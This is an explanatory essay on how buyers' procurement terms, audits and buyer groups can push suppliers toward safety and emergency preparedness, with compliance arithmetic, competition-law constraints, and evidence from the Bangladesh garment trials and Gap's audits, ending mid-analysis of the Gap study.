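# Procurement and supply-chain standards as levers for catastrophic-risk preparedness

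## How a buyer sets safety terms for its suppliers

Procurement is the work of choosing suppliers, agreeing terms with them and buying from them. Most of those terms concern price, quality and delivery, but a buyer can add others that have little to do with the goods, such as requiring the supplier to employ no children, treat its waste water or hold a fire drill. A procurement lever is a condition like these, which a buyer attaches to a purchase to change how the supplier behaves. Large companies use such levers mostly to address working conditions, pollution and bribery. It is harder to say whether they also work against dangers that could kill very many people, and whether they leave anyone better prepared when a disaster comes.

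### One requirement from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a refrigerator manufacturer buys the chemicals for its insulating foam from a plant that employs 400 people and stores a toxic liquid half a kilometre from a town. The manufacturer wants the plant to have an emergency plan and to prove that it has tested the plan.

A buyer first prequalifies suppliers, checking them against safety criteria before letting them compete for an order. Oil companies vet tankers this way before hiring them. The buyer sends the supplier's plant a questionnaire, with questions such as who is in charge in an emergency, when the last drill was held and what went wrong. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, recommends such criteria in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible Business Conduct*, partly because they keep out high-risk suppliers and partly because they increase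 the buyer's leverage over new ones. Leverage here means the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever causes the harm.

If the plant wins the order, the requirement goes into the contract, and its effect depends heavily on the wording. "The supplier shall maintain appropriate emergency arrangements" commits the plant to almost nothing, since an unused binder of procedures would satisfy it. If the clause requires one full drill a year, with the town's fire service present and a written report to the buyer within thirty days, both sides can check whether the plant has complied.

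The plant then has to provide evidence: the plan, the training records, the drill report, and a list of faults with a name and a date for each. All of this comes from the supplier, which could easily produce the paperwork without doing the work it describes. A drill report that lists six failures is probably better evidence of a working plan than one that lists none.

An audit is the usual check on the paperwork. In a third-party audit, the inspector is employed by neither the buyer nor the supplier, though either may pay for the audit. Together for Sustainability, a chemical-industry scheme founded in 2011 by the chief procurement officers of six multinational companies, is quite close to the invented case. It is a buyer group, meaning several buyers that apply common requirements or share inspection results. Under its *Third Party Audit Program* (2024), an auditor from an approved firm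 visits the site, interviews staff and works through a questionnaire that includes process safety and emergency preparedness. An audit of a 400-person plant normally takes two auditor-days and includes interviews with 15 employees. It covers 32 topics, from child labour to soil contamination, so the emergency plan would get about half an hour if the time were split evenly. The supplier knows the date in advance, chooses the audit firm from the approved list and pays it. Every member of the group can read the report if the supplier consents.

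Suppose the auditor finds a sensible plan that the night shift has never practised. To correct the fault, a process called remediation, the plant draws up a corrective action plan, agreed with the auditor, which lists each fault, the measure against it and a deadline. Together for Sustainability usually expects suppliers to resolve critical findings immediately, major ones within 12 months, and everything within 36 months, before a re-audit, according to its *Audit* page. If the auditor rates the night-shift problem as major rather than critical, the town may therefore go a year with a night shift that has never rehearsed a leak. A second visit or a desk review can then verify the repair. Buyers can also help to pay for it, and the OECD suggests low-interest loans, training, or a guarantee of continued orders.

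If the plant does nothing, the buyer can suspend its orders or leave. The OECD treats leaving as a last resort, when attempts to reduce a severe harm have failed, when there is no reasonable prospect of change, or when the supplier does not act at once on a severe risk. It asks buyers to weigh how much they depend on the supplier and what damage their departure would do. It also notes that leverage often depends on a real possibility of leaving. Some rules set a deadline. The OECD's *Responsible Disengagement* (2017) quotes one for buyers of minerals that covers bribery and fraud about a mineral's origin. If there is no significant measurable improvement within six months of the adoption of a risk plan, the buyer should suspend or end its purchases for at least three months. Together for Sustainability has no comparable rule. Its audits have no pass or fail result, and each member decides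 alone what to do about a bad report, so the refrigerator maker may drop the plant while a competitor goes on buying. The plant will compare the value of the lost orders with the cost of a few night drills.

### The forms a requirement takes

The buyer in the example wrote its own clause, but buyers more often start from a supplier code, a written list of practices that their suppliers must follow. The chip maker AMD has one that sets minimum social and environmental requirements for all its suppliers. Many firms instead use a shared code. The Responsible Business Alliance (2024), an industry group with its roots in electronics, publishes one that requires suppliers to identify possible emergencies, train their workers, hold a drill at least once a year (more often if local law requires it) and write recovery plans. The specific measures it lists are for a factory fire: detectors, extinguishing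 equipment and clear exits. The group revises the code every five years, according to its *Code of Conduct* page, and companies in many other industries now use it.

A buyer can also cite a named standard, such as ISO 14001 for environmental management, instead of drafting its own requirements. It can go further and require certification, a formal statement, usually made after an audit, that a supplier meets a published standard. Buyers like certificates because they save work. For example, Together for Sustainability offers a shorter audit to plants in the United States and Canada that hold a certificate under the chemical industry's Responsible Care scheme, though it stresses that its own audits are not certifications.

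None of this reaches the firms that sell raw materials to the plant, and the refrigerator maker may not even know their names. A flow-down clause can extend a requirement to them by obliging the supplier to impose it on its own suppliers. The Responsible Business Alliance and AMD both ask for this, one tier at a time, so whether the requirement reaches a firm depends on how seriously the firms between it and the buyer took the job of passing it on. Responsible Contracting's *Responsible Purchasing Code of Conduct*, a set of model terms, gives the buyer some of the responsibility. The buyer tells potential suppliers, before they sign, that they will have to pass its standards on and supply information about their own business partners, and it promises support where feasible.

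Other clauses give the buyer powers. A right to audit lets it send in an inspector. A duty to report incidents requires the plant to call the buyer after a leak and, if the clause is well drafted, after a near miss. A right to suspend lets the buyer stop ordering without breaking the contract. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (2022) requires close equivalents of all these terms in the contracts that banks and insurers sign with their technology suppliers. Where the service supports a critical function, the supplier must "implement and test business contingency plans" and grant "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" to the financial firm, anyone it appoints, and the regulator. The AFM, the Dutch financial regulator, also lists support during incidents, a reporting obligation, and termination rights with notice periods.

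Any requirement can specify either a practice, such as "Hold a drill every year," or a result, such as "In a drill, everyone reaches the assembly point within eight minutes." The agreed service levels in those European technology contracts are also results. Specifying a result is attractive because the buyer gets what it wants and the supplier can choose the cheapest way to achieve it.

A supplier's past record is a poor guide to its risk of a rare disaster. Kunreuther and Useem, two professors at the Wharton business school, advise executives to think of a 1-in-100 chance of disaster next year as a chance of more than 1 in 5 over the next 25 years. But a plant that runs this risk every year still has a 78% chance of getting through 25 years without a disaster, compared with about 98% for a plant ten times safer. A buyer that demands "no serious leak in 25 years" will therefore accept most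 of the dangerous plants along with nearly all the safe ones. For harms this rare, the buyer has to ask for particular practices or test results instead, and hope that they are relevant to a real disaster.

### What the buyer is trying to protect

The refrigerator maker could want the emergency plan for several different purposes, and evidence that a requirement serves one does not show that it serves the others.

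A buyer may want to protect its own supply, since without foam the assembly line stops. Together for Sustainability's *What we do* page lists a lower risk of supply disruption and protection of reputation as benefits for buyers. Kunreuther and Useem similarly treat catastrophe as something that happens to the firm. Their cases include the scandals at Volkswagen and Wells Fargo, and the disruption that carmakers suffered after the 2011 Japanese earthquake because they relied on single sources. The natural remedies for disruption are a second supplier and a larger stock. But a larger stock of toxic liquid at the plant makes a leak worse for the town, even though it protects the assembly line.

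A buyer may instead want to prevent an accident at the supplier to protect the workers and the neighbours. The neighbours are not party to the sale or the contract, so economists call harm to them an externality. A buyer can ignore this harm without affecting its own deliveries. The OECD warns that many companies take "risk" to mean risks to themselves, whereas its own guidelines take an "outward-facing approach" that covers harm to people, the environment and society.

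The most ambitious aim is to reduce a risk to the world at large. A risk is catastrophic if it could cause harm on a national or global scale, and existential if it threatens humanity's survival or long-term future. Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*) defines these terms slightly differently. A "catastrophic incident" is a disaster that causes extraordinary casualties or disruption, and it can be limited to one region. A "global catastrophic risk" could seriously harm or set back human civilisation worldwide, and "existential risk" covers only human extinction. Congress gave as examples severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and threats from emerging technologies.

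A leak at the foam plant could kill hundreds of people and still be far smaller than a national or global catastrophe. Some suppliers, such as companies that make DNA to order or frontier AI developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models), might affect people far beyond their own sites. Studies that count late deliveries are relevant to protecting supply, and studies that count injuries are relevant to preventing accidents at suppliers. Neither kind measures catastrophic risk, but injury studies may show whether suppliers respond to a buyer's conditions.

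Prevention also needs to be kept separate from preparedness, which is the ability to limit harm and keep essential functions going once a disaster has begun. A stronger tank prevents a leak, while a siren, a practised evacuation and a hospital with the right antidote affect how many people die if one occurs. The OECD similarly distinguishes prevention from mitigation and names prevention as the primary goal, which is probably one reason most supplier codes cover preparedness so briefly.

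Some buyers ask for preparedness directly. The American government pays for health care through two programmes, Medicare (mainly for the old) and Medicaid (for the poor), and since 2016 a federal rule has made emergency planning a condition of taking part. *ESRD Crosswalk* (2022), a checklist for dialysis centres, requires them to maintain an emergency programme for natural and man-made disasters and to coordinate it with federal, state, tribal, regional and local authorities. Inspectors cannot wait for a disaster to test whether a clinic is ready, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. HFM Magazine's *CMS data highlights opportunities to advance emergency preparedness* advises health-care organisations to check their plans for food, water, medicines and staff in a long emergency, and to use the written reviews of their exercises to show that they have improved.

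### Who the buyers are

A buyer's leverage over a supplier depends on how much it buys. If the refrigerator maker takes 3% of the plant's output, the plant has little commercial reason to act on its questionnaire. Buyer groups exist partly to solve this problem by combining their members' leverage. Together for Sustainability puts its members' combined purchasing at more than €300 billion on one of its web pages and at more than €500 billion a year on another. The OECD encourages buyers to set common requirements for a supplier they share, with due regard for competition law, which limits what rival companies may agree among themselves.

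Governments are the largest buyers. The American federal government spends nearly $700 billion a year on goods and services from contractors, according to *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024). Smaller public bodies can pool their demands, as companies do. Polsky and Doty describe a coalition of more than 150 local, county and state agencies, led by the city of San José, that has drawn up standard contract clauses for AI systems and a common fact sheet that a seller fills in once for many customers.

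Procurement overlaps with other ways of putting pressure on a company. Regulation binds every firm in a jurisdiction, and the state can punish those that disobey, while a purchasing condition binds only firms that want the order but can apply to their operations in other countries. The two can merge, as when European law dictates what a bank must put in its contracts. An insurer can also set safety conditions, but its own money is at stake only for the losses that the policy covers. Investors can put pressure on the whole company by voting, asking questions at annual meetings and writing joint letters, but they usually have no right to enter a plant and request its drill reports.

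### What kinds of evidence exist

Evidence on whether contract clauses prevent existential catastrophes comes from reasoning, from smaller and more common harms, and from what buyers and suppliers have put on record, because nobody can count the catastrophes a clause has averted.

- Economic theory can show when it pays a supplier to comply, and which protections a profit-seeking buyer has no reason to ask for.
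- Experiments, and natural events that resemble them, can show that a change in a buyer's enforcement caused a change in suppliers' conduct.
- Statistical studies of codes, audits and certificates can show patterns across thousands of firms, provided the researchers can rule out a selection effect, in which certified suppliers look safer only because safer suppliers sought the certificate.
- Ship casualty records can show whether tankers under the scrutiny of oil companies have fewer accidents, in a trade with enough accidents to count.
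- Compliance records can show how many suppliers meet a rule when somebody checks, though not whether the rule makes anyone safer.
- Case histories can show how a requirement held up in an actual disaster, one disaster at a time.
- The contracts that buyers now write for AI systems can show what buyers ask for, and what they leave out.

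## Theory: when suppliers comply and what buyers fail to ask for

The foam plant's choice between losing orders and paying for night drills is a comparison of two costs. In a simplified form, a supplier that cares only about profit adopts a control if:

*yearly cost of the control < revenue × share of revenue from buyers who enforce × profit margin × chance of detecting a breach × chance that the buyer then leaves*

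The right-hand side is the profit the supplier can expect to lose each year by ignoring the requirement. The condition and the figures used with it below are only illustrations.

### When compliance pays

Suppose a supplier has $100m in revenue and a 10% profit margin. Buyers who enforce their requirements account for 30% of its sales, so $3m of its yearly profit depends on them. They have a 50% chance of detecting a breach and, if they do, a 20% chance of leaving. The supplier's expected loss from a breach is therefore $300,000 a year. It will pay $200,000 a year for emergency training, but not $1m a year for better containment around its tanks. If these buyers accounted for 80% of sales and had an 80% chance of leaving, the expected loss would be $3.2m a year, and the supplier would pay for the containment too.

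The terms multiply, so one weak term can waste the effort buyers put into the others. With 30% of sales at stake and a 0.2 chance that a buyer who finds a breach will leave, perfect inspection would raise the expected loss only from $0.3m to $0.6m, since most buyers would stay. Raising the chance of leaving to 0.8 instead would increase the expected loss to $1.2m with no extra audits.

*The New Wal-Mart Effect* (Vandenbergh, 2007) recounts Ronald Mitchell's research on ballast water from oil tankers, the largest source of oil pollution from ships. Firms largely failed to comply with a treaty that limited discharges, probably because discharges at sea are hard to detect. Far more complied with a rule to install pollution-control equipment. Detection and punishment were both close to certain under that rule, because insurers and classification societies (private bodies that certify ships) could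 easily check for the equipment, and a tanker without their papers could not trade internationally.

The condition leaves out several things that can change the answer. A 10% margin understates the short-run cost of losing an order if half of the supplier's costs are fixed, such as rent and loan payments. Losing a $1m order then saves the supplier only $450,000 and leaves it $550,000 worse off. The supplier also loses more than one year's profit if the buyer stays away for five years.

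The supplier's own market power weakens its incentive to comply. If it can replace three quarters of the lost orders with sales to other customers, its expected loss falls from $3.2m to $0.8m. Buyers are also less likely to leave the only maker of something they need, and many companies that buy from frontier AI developers may be in that position.

A buyer can pay suppliers extra for complying as well as threaten to withdraw orders. A 1% price premium on $30m of sales is worth $0.3m, as much as the threat in the weaker example. But a supplier that cheats undetected also collects the premium, so if the chance of detection is 0.5, the premium adds only $0.15m to the incentive to comply.

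The supplier may also fake compliance. Suppose that a control costs $1m a year, that buyers who enforce the standard account for 80% of the supplier's sales, and that $50,000 of false paperwork would cut the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.1. Faking would then cost the supplier $0.69m a year, including the remaining risk of losing orders, which is cheaper than complying. Some of these terms can be measured, and researchers have studied how suppliers in Costa Rica responded when multinational buyers enforced their codes.

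### What a buyer has no reason to ask for

All this assumes that the buyer wants the control. For the worst disasters, it has little financial reason to, because it would bear only a small share of the loss. Suppose that a supplier's activity has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1tn loss, of which the buyer would bear at most $10bn, perhaps because that is all the buyer is worth. The expected loss is $1bn a year for society and $10m for the buyer. A control that halves the chance is worth $500m a year to society and $5m to the buyer. If it costs $20m a year, a profit-seeking buyer will not pay for it, even though the benefit to society is 25 times the cost.

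The gap between what reducing the risk is worth to society and what it is worth to the buyer grows with the size of the disaster, because a company cannot lose more than it has. If the possible loss is $100tn, close to a year of the world's output, halving the chance of the disaster is worth $50bn a year to society but still $5m to the buyer.

The gap is widest for existential risk. The prospect of lawsuits and lost customers after an ordinary disaster gives a company some reason to be careful. These penalties can't deter a company if the disaster would leave no one to impose them. Much of the loss would also fall on people not yet born, who can't sue or take their business elsewhere. Buyers therefore have to inspect suppliers' controls and penalize missing ones before any harm occurs.

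Executives also want to avoid dying in a catastrophe, which may lead some companies to ask more of their suppliers than they could justify financially. But this is a weak motive for any one purchasing manager, because a single company's requirement would barely change the world's risk and its rivals would get the same protection without paying for it.

Loan contracts show what parties tend to ask for when their own money is at stake. Vandenbergh reports on credit agreements that companies filed with the American securities regulator in late 2001. Among those with environmental terms, 88% required the borrower to obey the law and 15% required it to exceed legal requirements. A lender can lose money when a borrower is fined, but it usually loses nothing from legal pollution.

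### Whether a price on risk closes the gap

Some writers on AI hope that financial self-interest will do much of this work. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence can all push developers towards safety, because companies already see AI risk as a business risk. They value an investment in AI with this formula:

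RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value. E(X) is the expected financial return, the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The standard deviation, σ(X), measures how widely the outcomes vary, and λ measures how much the investor dislikes that variation. A cautious firm has a high λ, so it marks down uncertain projects heavily.

The externality example provides a test. Suppose a firm's AI system earns $100m a year and carries the same 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1tn disaster, of which the firm would bear $10bn. E(X) is then $90m and σ(X) is about $316m. With λ at 0.1, the RAV is about $58m. A control that halves the chance of disaster raises E(X) by $5m and lowers σ(X) by about $93m, which adds about $14m to the RAV. Risk aversion nearly triples what the firm would pay for the control, but that amount is still less than 3% of the control's $500m value to society.

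A higher λ does not really help. λ would have to exceed 5 for the firm to value the control at $500m, and at that level the system's RAV is about minus $1.6bn, so the firm would never use the system. It would also turn down many harmless projects because their returns are uncertain.

Tomei and colleagues concede that E(X), which they define as the private return, does not inherently include externalities unless somebody adds them. If somebody adds the whole trillion, E(X) falls to minus $900m, and the firm should drop the system whatever its λ. Even with the control, E(X) is minus $400m. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on how much of the externality the firm counts, and it has no financial reason to count any.

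Standard deviation is also an odd measure of catastrophic risk. σ(X) is the same for a yearly coin toss to win or lose $316m, a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10bn, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of *winning* $10bn.

The paper acknowledges that its formula may miss fines, legal liability and ethical breaches, and it doesn't claim that market forces alone can protect society. It still argues that using the formula should reduce harm to outsiders. That follows only where outsiders' losses rise and fall with the firm's own, as when a chatbot leaks customer data and the company loses the customers. The argument therefore doesn't cover a disaster that does a hundred times more damage than the company is worth.

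They also propose standard disclosures about AI systems, so that buyers know what they are getting, and model investors' caution as λ(I) = λ₀e^(sI), where I is the information gap between insiders and the market and λ₀ is caution when there is no gap. Ignorance makes investors more cautious if s is positive and bolder if s is negative. Because the sign of s is left open, the model can't predict whether disclosure would lead firms to take more risk or less.

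They cite the Apollo programme, in which NASA's strict purchasing rules coincided with more reliable technology. But NASA stood to lose its own astronauts and rockets, so Apollo is evidence of what a buyer demands when it would bear the harm itself. They also describe the American military, with a budget of $916 billion, as the world's largest single customer. A government is a more promising buyer than a company for this purpose, because it has at least some reason to consider harm to its citizens that a company would leave out.

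### Why some buyers ask for more anyway

Some companies ask their suppliers for things that mainly benefit strangers. Vandenbergh, a law professor, treats supply contracts with such terms as a form of global governance because they serve purposes normally left to the state, such as limiting pollution, although no government is a party to them. He examined 74 large firms in eight retail and industrial sectors and found that 53% imposed environmental requirements on suppliers. Those firms made more than 78% of the group's $2.8tn in sales. He did not pick the sectors at random, so the percentages may not hold for large companies in general.

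Consumer pressure, often organised by campaigners, explains part of this. Home Depot, a chain of hardware stores, adopted its rules only after hundreds of protests, and its rival Lowe's reportedly followed after two phone calls. But seven of the ten largest makers of industrial machinery also had requirements, although they face little pressure from consumers, while none of the aluminium producers did.

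Some of the other motives are selfish. Wal-Mart worried about its long-term supply of wild fish before it required certification. A large buyer may also gain from raising its rivals' costs. If fishing fleets buy special nets to satisfy Wal-Mart and then charge all their customers more, Wal-Mart's competitors help pay for the nets.

These motives apply only weakly to catastrophic risk. Campaigners can photograph a felled forest but not a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of disaster. Buyers who worry about supply protect only the resources they use. Vandenbergh also asks to whom such contracts should be accountable. The only group he finds unambiguous is the importing firm's customers, and most people harmed by a global catastrophe would not be among them.

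In his account, private contracts reduce harm only if many firms adopt standards, the standards are demanding enough, and suppliers carry them out. His evidence is good mainly on adoption. Of the 74 firms, 24 required some specific environmental performance, 22 required suppliers to obey local law, and 12 required an environmental management system (some firms did more than one of these). A duty to obey the law adds little where the law is weak, and a supplier can satisfy a management standard such as ISO 14001 by setting itself easy targets. He knew of no systematic study of whether suppliers carried out the requirements, and he found little sign that many requirements reached beyond direct suppliers.

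Vandenbergh still concludes that private contracting is often better than the realistic alternative, which is lax regulation in the exporting country and no contract terms. His argument also applies to catastrophic risks that no regulator covers, but it is weaker where a private scheme delays regulation, which he accepts can happen.

### Free-riding among buyers

Even buyers that would benefit from a safer supplier may each wait for the others to act. Suppose that ten buyers each take 10% of the $100m supplier's output, and that the control costs $1m a year. One buyer that enforces alone, with a 0.5 chance of detection and a 0.8 chance of leaving, creates an expected loss of $0.4m, which is less than the cost of the control. Three such buyers create an expected loss of $1.2m, so the supplier complies. The other seven then get a safer supplier without paying for an audit or threatening to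 leave. Because every buyer would prefer to be in that position, too few may enforce.

Buyers can reduce free-riding by adopting common requirements. If all of a supplier's buyers apply the same rule, none gains a cost advantage by ignoring it, and one audit can replace many. But the group may settle for whatever its least willing member will accept, and one careless auditor can mislead every member. Members of Together for Sustainability share audits, but each decides for itself whether to drop a supplier. The scheme therefore helps them detect violations but doesn't stop them from relying on others to drop the supplier.

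### What competition law allows

Competition law is one reason why groups of buyers limit how far they cooperate. Agreements on price between competing buyers are the clearest offence. In 2020 the European Commission fined several buyers of ethylene, a raw material for plastics, €260m for coordinating how they negotiated prices with sellers, according to Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry*. American courts generally treat an agreement solely on purchase prices as illegal in itself. They judge many other collaborations more leniently, by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, and the article argues that arrangements like Together for Sustainability's shared audits should be judged this way.

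American companies have little official guidance on which collaborations with competitors are legal. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on the subject in December 2024. In February 2026 they opened an inquiry into replacing them, which asked whether "conditional dealing with competitors" needs guidance. The revision was still under way in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Eleven states and the District of Columbia want the agencies to keep judging case by case and to refuse exemptions for particular industries, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*.

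AI developers have raised the same problem from the seller's side. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded to the idea of an exemption for safety cooperation by saying that combining one with regulation "sure sounds like moat-digging", while the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division suggested that existing law already leaves room for such work. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports both remarks and adds that a 2014 policy statement offers some reassurance to companies that share technical warnings about cyber threats, but does not necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or release dates. By the same logic, companies that buy AI systems could probably share fault reports with less legal risk than they could agree to boycott a model.

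European Union competition rules give buyers more room to set joint standards. In June 2023 the Commission adopted guidelines with a chapter on sustainability agreements between competitors. Colangelo (2024) calls their treatment of joint standards a "soft safe harbour", because an agreement that meets certain conditions is presumed harmless to competition. The law firm Slaughter and May counts six conditions, all of which must be met. *Setting a standard for sustainability guidance* (2023), on the Kluwer Competition Law Blog, notes that members may agree to treat the standard as a binding minimum. If the standard raises prices or lowers quality, the safe harbour applies only up to a market share of 20%, which Conventus Law expects broad industry schemes will often exceed.

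That limit makes the compliance condition harder to meet. If a group with 20% of the market also takes 20% of a supplier's output, the supplier's expected loss from not complying is $0.8m, assuming a 0.5 chance of detection and a 0.8 chance that the buyers then leave. If the group took 80% of the output, the expected loss would be $3.2m. Larger groups can still be lawful, but they need a full assessment of their effects. Reed Smith's *European Commission gives green light to certain types of sustainability agreements* advises that the authorities are more likely to accept the aim as genuine if there is a system of monitoring and enforcement.

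Competitors may also share a database about their suppliers' sustainability but may not oblige one another to buy from the suppliers in it, according to Mondaq's *The Commission takes a step in the right direction*. Buyers can therefore work together more easily to detect noncompliant suppliers than to stop buying from them. A binding minimum standard narrows this gap, because a member would break it by continuing to buy from a supplier that fails to meet it.

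De Brauw (2025), a Dutch law firm, notes that for almost three years no company seems to have asked the Commission for individual advice on a sustainability plan under these rules. The first letter of advice came in July 2025. Squire Patton Boggs' *European Commission issues informal guidance on a sustainability agreement* explains that APM Terminals and other port operators wanted to buy electric container-handling equipment jointly and set minimum technical specifications for it. The Commission endorsed the plan, which is voluntary and open to others. The case was fairly easy because the operators were offering manufacturers new orders and punishing nobody.

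Brazil's soy trade is a harder case because the major traders jointly refused to buy some of the soy. Under a pact launched in 2006, they stopped buying soy from Amazon land cleared after a cut-off date, now July 2008. According to AP's *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (2026), a study in *Science* credits the pact with reducing deforestation in at-risk areas by 35% over its first decade. Much of the benefit went to people outside the soy trade. Farmers objected that the pact was stricter than national law, which lets them clear 20% of their land in the Amazon.

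In August 2025 Brazil's competition authority, CADE, began investigating 30 soy traders over a possible purchasing cartel (Bloomberg, *Brazil Probes Soy Traders as Amazon Pact Raises Cartel Worry*, 2025). It ordered the traders to stop their audits and supplier lists, but later delayed the order until the end of the year. One commissioner argued that sharing suppliers' names and sales volumes can weaken competition even when nobody discusses prices. This objection would apply to almost any buyer group that pools its inspections.

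The Supreme Court upheld the pact on 12 August 2026 and ordered CADE to close its cases, according to Agência Brasil's *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja* (2026). Justice Flávio Dino, who wrote the leading opinion, found no competition offence. TNOnline's *STF valida leis que punem signatárias da moratória da soja* reports that Justice Dias Toffoli thought the pact was a cartel but that CADE should decide the question.

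By then the major traders had left the pact. Soy-growing states had passed laws that took tax benefits away from its members, and in January the traders chose to keep the benefits. The court upheld those laws in the same ruling. The *Science* study estimates that the end of the pact could cause up to 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over the next decade.

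## Experiments and near-experiments on buyers' enforcement

The soy traders gave up their joint refusal to buy when it began to cost them tax benefits. Clothing companies buying from Bangladesh kept up their own joint refusal for more than five years and let an economist randomise one part of the scheme. Randomisation helps because suppliers also improve for other reasons, such as a new law, a new manager or a recent disaster, and a buyer can easily take credit for those improvements.

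### Rana Plaza and the two buyer groups

In 2013 Rana Plaza, a complex of garment factories in Bangladesh, collapsed and killed 1,134 workers. Labour organisations had identified at least 128 deaths and 1,866 injuries in the industry in the year before the collapse, according to *Multinational enforcement of labor law* (Boudreau 2023). Many large buyers were already monitoring their Bangladeshi suppliers, each through its own programme.

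Under pressure to act together, the buyers split into two groups. European buyers signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with labour unions and accepted legally binding arbitration. Several American retailers objected to the arbitration clause and the unions' role, so they formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. The two groups oversaw many aspects of safety in 60–70% of the industry. The government oversaw the rest with help from the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO).

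The Alliance's 29 members, among them Walmart, Target and Gap, accounted for most North American garment imports from Bangladesh. They bought from between 600 and 700 factories, which employed 1.21 million workers. Every supplier had to undergo a building-safety audit, make the necessary repairs and take part in worker training. A factory that did not comply lost the business of all the members at once, so no member could leave the punishment to the others. The Alliance suspended 179 factories in about five and a half years, equal to more than a quarter of its members' supplier base. The chance of losing the buyers, often the weak term in the compliance condition, was therefore substantial.

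A buyer can promise to enforce safety rules and then keep ordering from a dangerous factory because it is cheap. Under the Accord, such a buyer could face arbitration, a risk the Alliance's founders had declined to accept.

The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, as set out in its members' agreement. Twenty-two of the 29 members joined Nirapon, a successor with similar tasks that was still operating in mid-2023.

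### A trial of enforced safety committees

In July 2013 Bangladesh amended its labour law to require every factory with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee made up of equal numbers of workers and managers. The committee must meet and assess the factory's risks at least once a quarter, help oversee emergency planning, and organise regular drills for fires, earthquakes and other disasters. Factory owners saw the committees as a step towards collective bargaining and resisted them. The government took more than two years to publish the detailed rules and then did little to enforce them.

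The Alliance decided to enforce the law itself. It trained four members of each committee for two days, had the committee write an action plan, and monitored the plan for six months by email, phone and site visits. Factories had to send evidence within two or three days of each required activity, and those that repeatedly failed moved closer to suspension.

Boudreau, an economist at Columbia University, worked with the Alliance to randomise which factories entered the programme first. Of 84 factories, which together employed nearly 92,000 workers, 41 entered during 2017 and 2018, while the other 43 were the control group and entered after the study. The Alliance helped fund the research, but no sponsor had a right to review or veto the paper. Boudreau published the results in *Econometrica* in 2024.

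Her team visited each factory three times over about ten months. They interviewed randomly chosen workers, photographed records and, on the second and third visits, checked conditions on the production floor. Four factories dropped out, three because the Alliance had suspended them for slow progress on building repairs.

At the first visit, all but one factory had a committee on paper, but only 15% of the committees had ever assessed the factory's risks. At the second visit, the figure was still 15% in the control group, compared with 56% among the factories that faced enforcement. Boudreau's index of overall compliance averages many measures, each scaled by how much it varies between factories. The index rose by 0.20 standard deviations, so on average a measure improved by about a fifth of its usual spread.

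The stronger committees seem to have made the factories slightly safer. The safety index rose by 0.15 standard deviations, mainly because treated factories did better when the researchers inspected the floor. For example, workers were 9–18% more likely to use guarded machines and wear the required protective equipment. The result is borderline significant after Boudreau adjusts for testing several outcomes.

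Daily visits to factory clinics fell by 15–16%, though only 62 factories had usable records. Officially recorded injuries, however, rose by 25%. That rise is not statistically significant and came entirely from minor injuries, which suggests that factories were recording a larger share of their injuries. A buyer that judged suppliers by their injury registers might have given lower ratings to the factories that were improving.

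Boudreau detected no fall in wages, employment or productivity. The estimated falls in wages and employment were all 1.5% or less and could easily be chance, and a fall in productivity of more than about 3.4% is unlikely. But the Alliance mostly asked for meetings, inspections and reports, which are cheap. The committees made no detectable difference to the factories' progress on building repairs, which often required large investments. Those repairs are much closer to what might have saved the workers at Rana Plaza. The trial can't show whether the Alliance's own repair programme worked, because the control factories had to take part too.

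Compliance rose by 0.42 standard deviations in the better-managed factories, which Boudreau identified by how often managers held production meetings with workers, and by only 0.12 in the others. The safety index also rose more in the better-managed factories (0.24 against 0.05), although that difference could be due to chance. If bad management makes a factory dangerous, the programme helped the more dangerous factories less. Workers in the worse-managed factories also became less satisfied with their jobs.

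The trial also shows that paperwork can differ greatly from practice, even when factories risk suspension. At 13 of the 36 treated factories that had entered the programme by the second visit, the committee had not assessed any risks, although it had done so according to the Alliance's records. In a couple of these cases the factory had falsified the record, and in a few others managers had carried out the assessment without the committee. In the control group, 24% of senior managers overstated their progress on building repairs, according to the *Supplement to "Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law"* (2024).

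The gain in compliance was still there three to four months after the intensive monitoring ended, but the gain in safety had shrunk to 0.08 standard deviations, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or the original 0.15. In IGC's *Improving labour standards*, a summary of the trial, Boudreau observes that factories kept up the improvements that were easy to see, while the less visible ones faded slightly. Buyers who want suppliers' plans to work in an emergency will probably need to keep checking them.

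### What a threat adds to help

The Alliance combined help with threats, so Boudreau's trial cannot separate their effects. Gap's wider supply chain offers a way to separate them, because the company gave failing factories only help until 2016 and then added a threat. *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020) covers ten years of audits at 1,366 of Gap's supplier factories in 33 countries.

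Gap audits each factory about once a year, usually with its own staff, who check for more than 700 kinds of violation. A computer calculates a score from the findings after the auditor has left, and a factory below a fixed threshold fails. Before 2016, Gap monitored failing factories more closely and gave them extra technical help. From mid-2016, the managers who place Gap's orders also warned these factories that they could lose Gap's business. Gap usually gave a factory a second chance before dropping it.

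The researchers used regression discontinuity to compare factories that had narrowly failed an audit with factories that had narrowly passed. A factory one point below the threshold is much like a factory one point above it, because neither the managers nor the auditor can control the score that precisely. If the two groups differ at the next audit, the failing grade is the likely cause.

| Period | What a failing grade brought | Effect on next audit score | 95% confidence interval | Audits near the threshold |
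|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | Extra help | −1.2 points | −4.0 to 1.6 | 1,164 |
| 2015 to mid-2016 | Extra help | −2.2 points | −19.6 to 15.1 | 172 |
| Mid-2016 to 2019 | Extra help and a threat to orders | +11.6 points | 2.8 to 20.4 | 275 |

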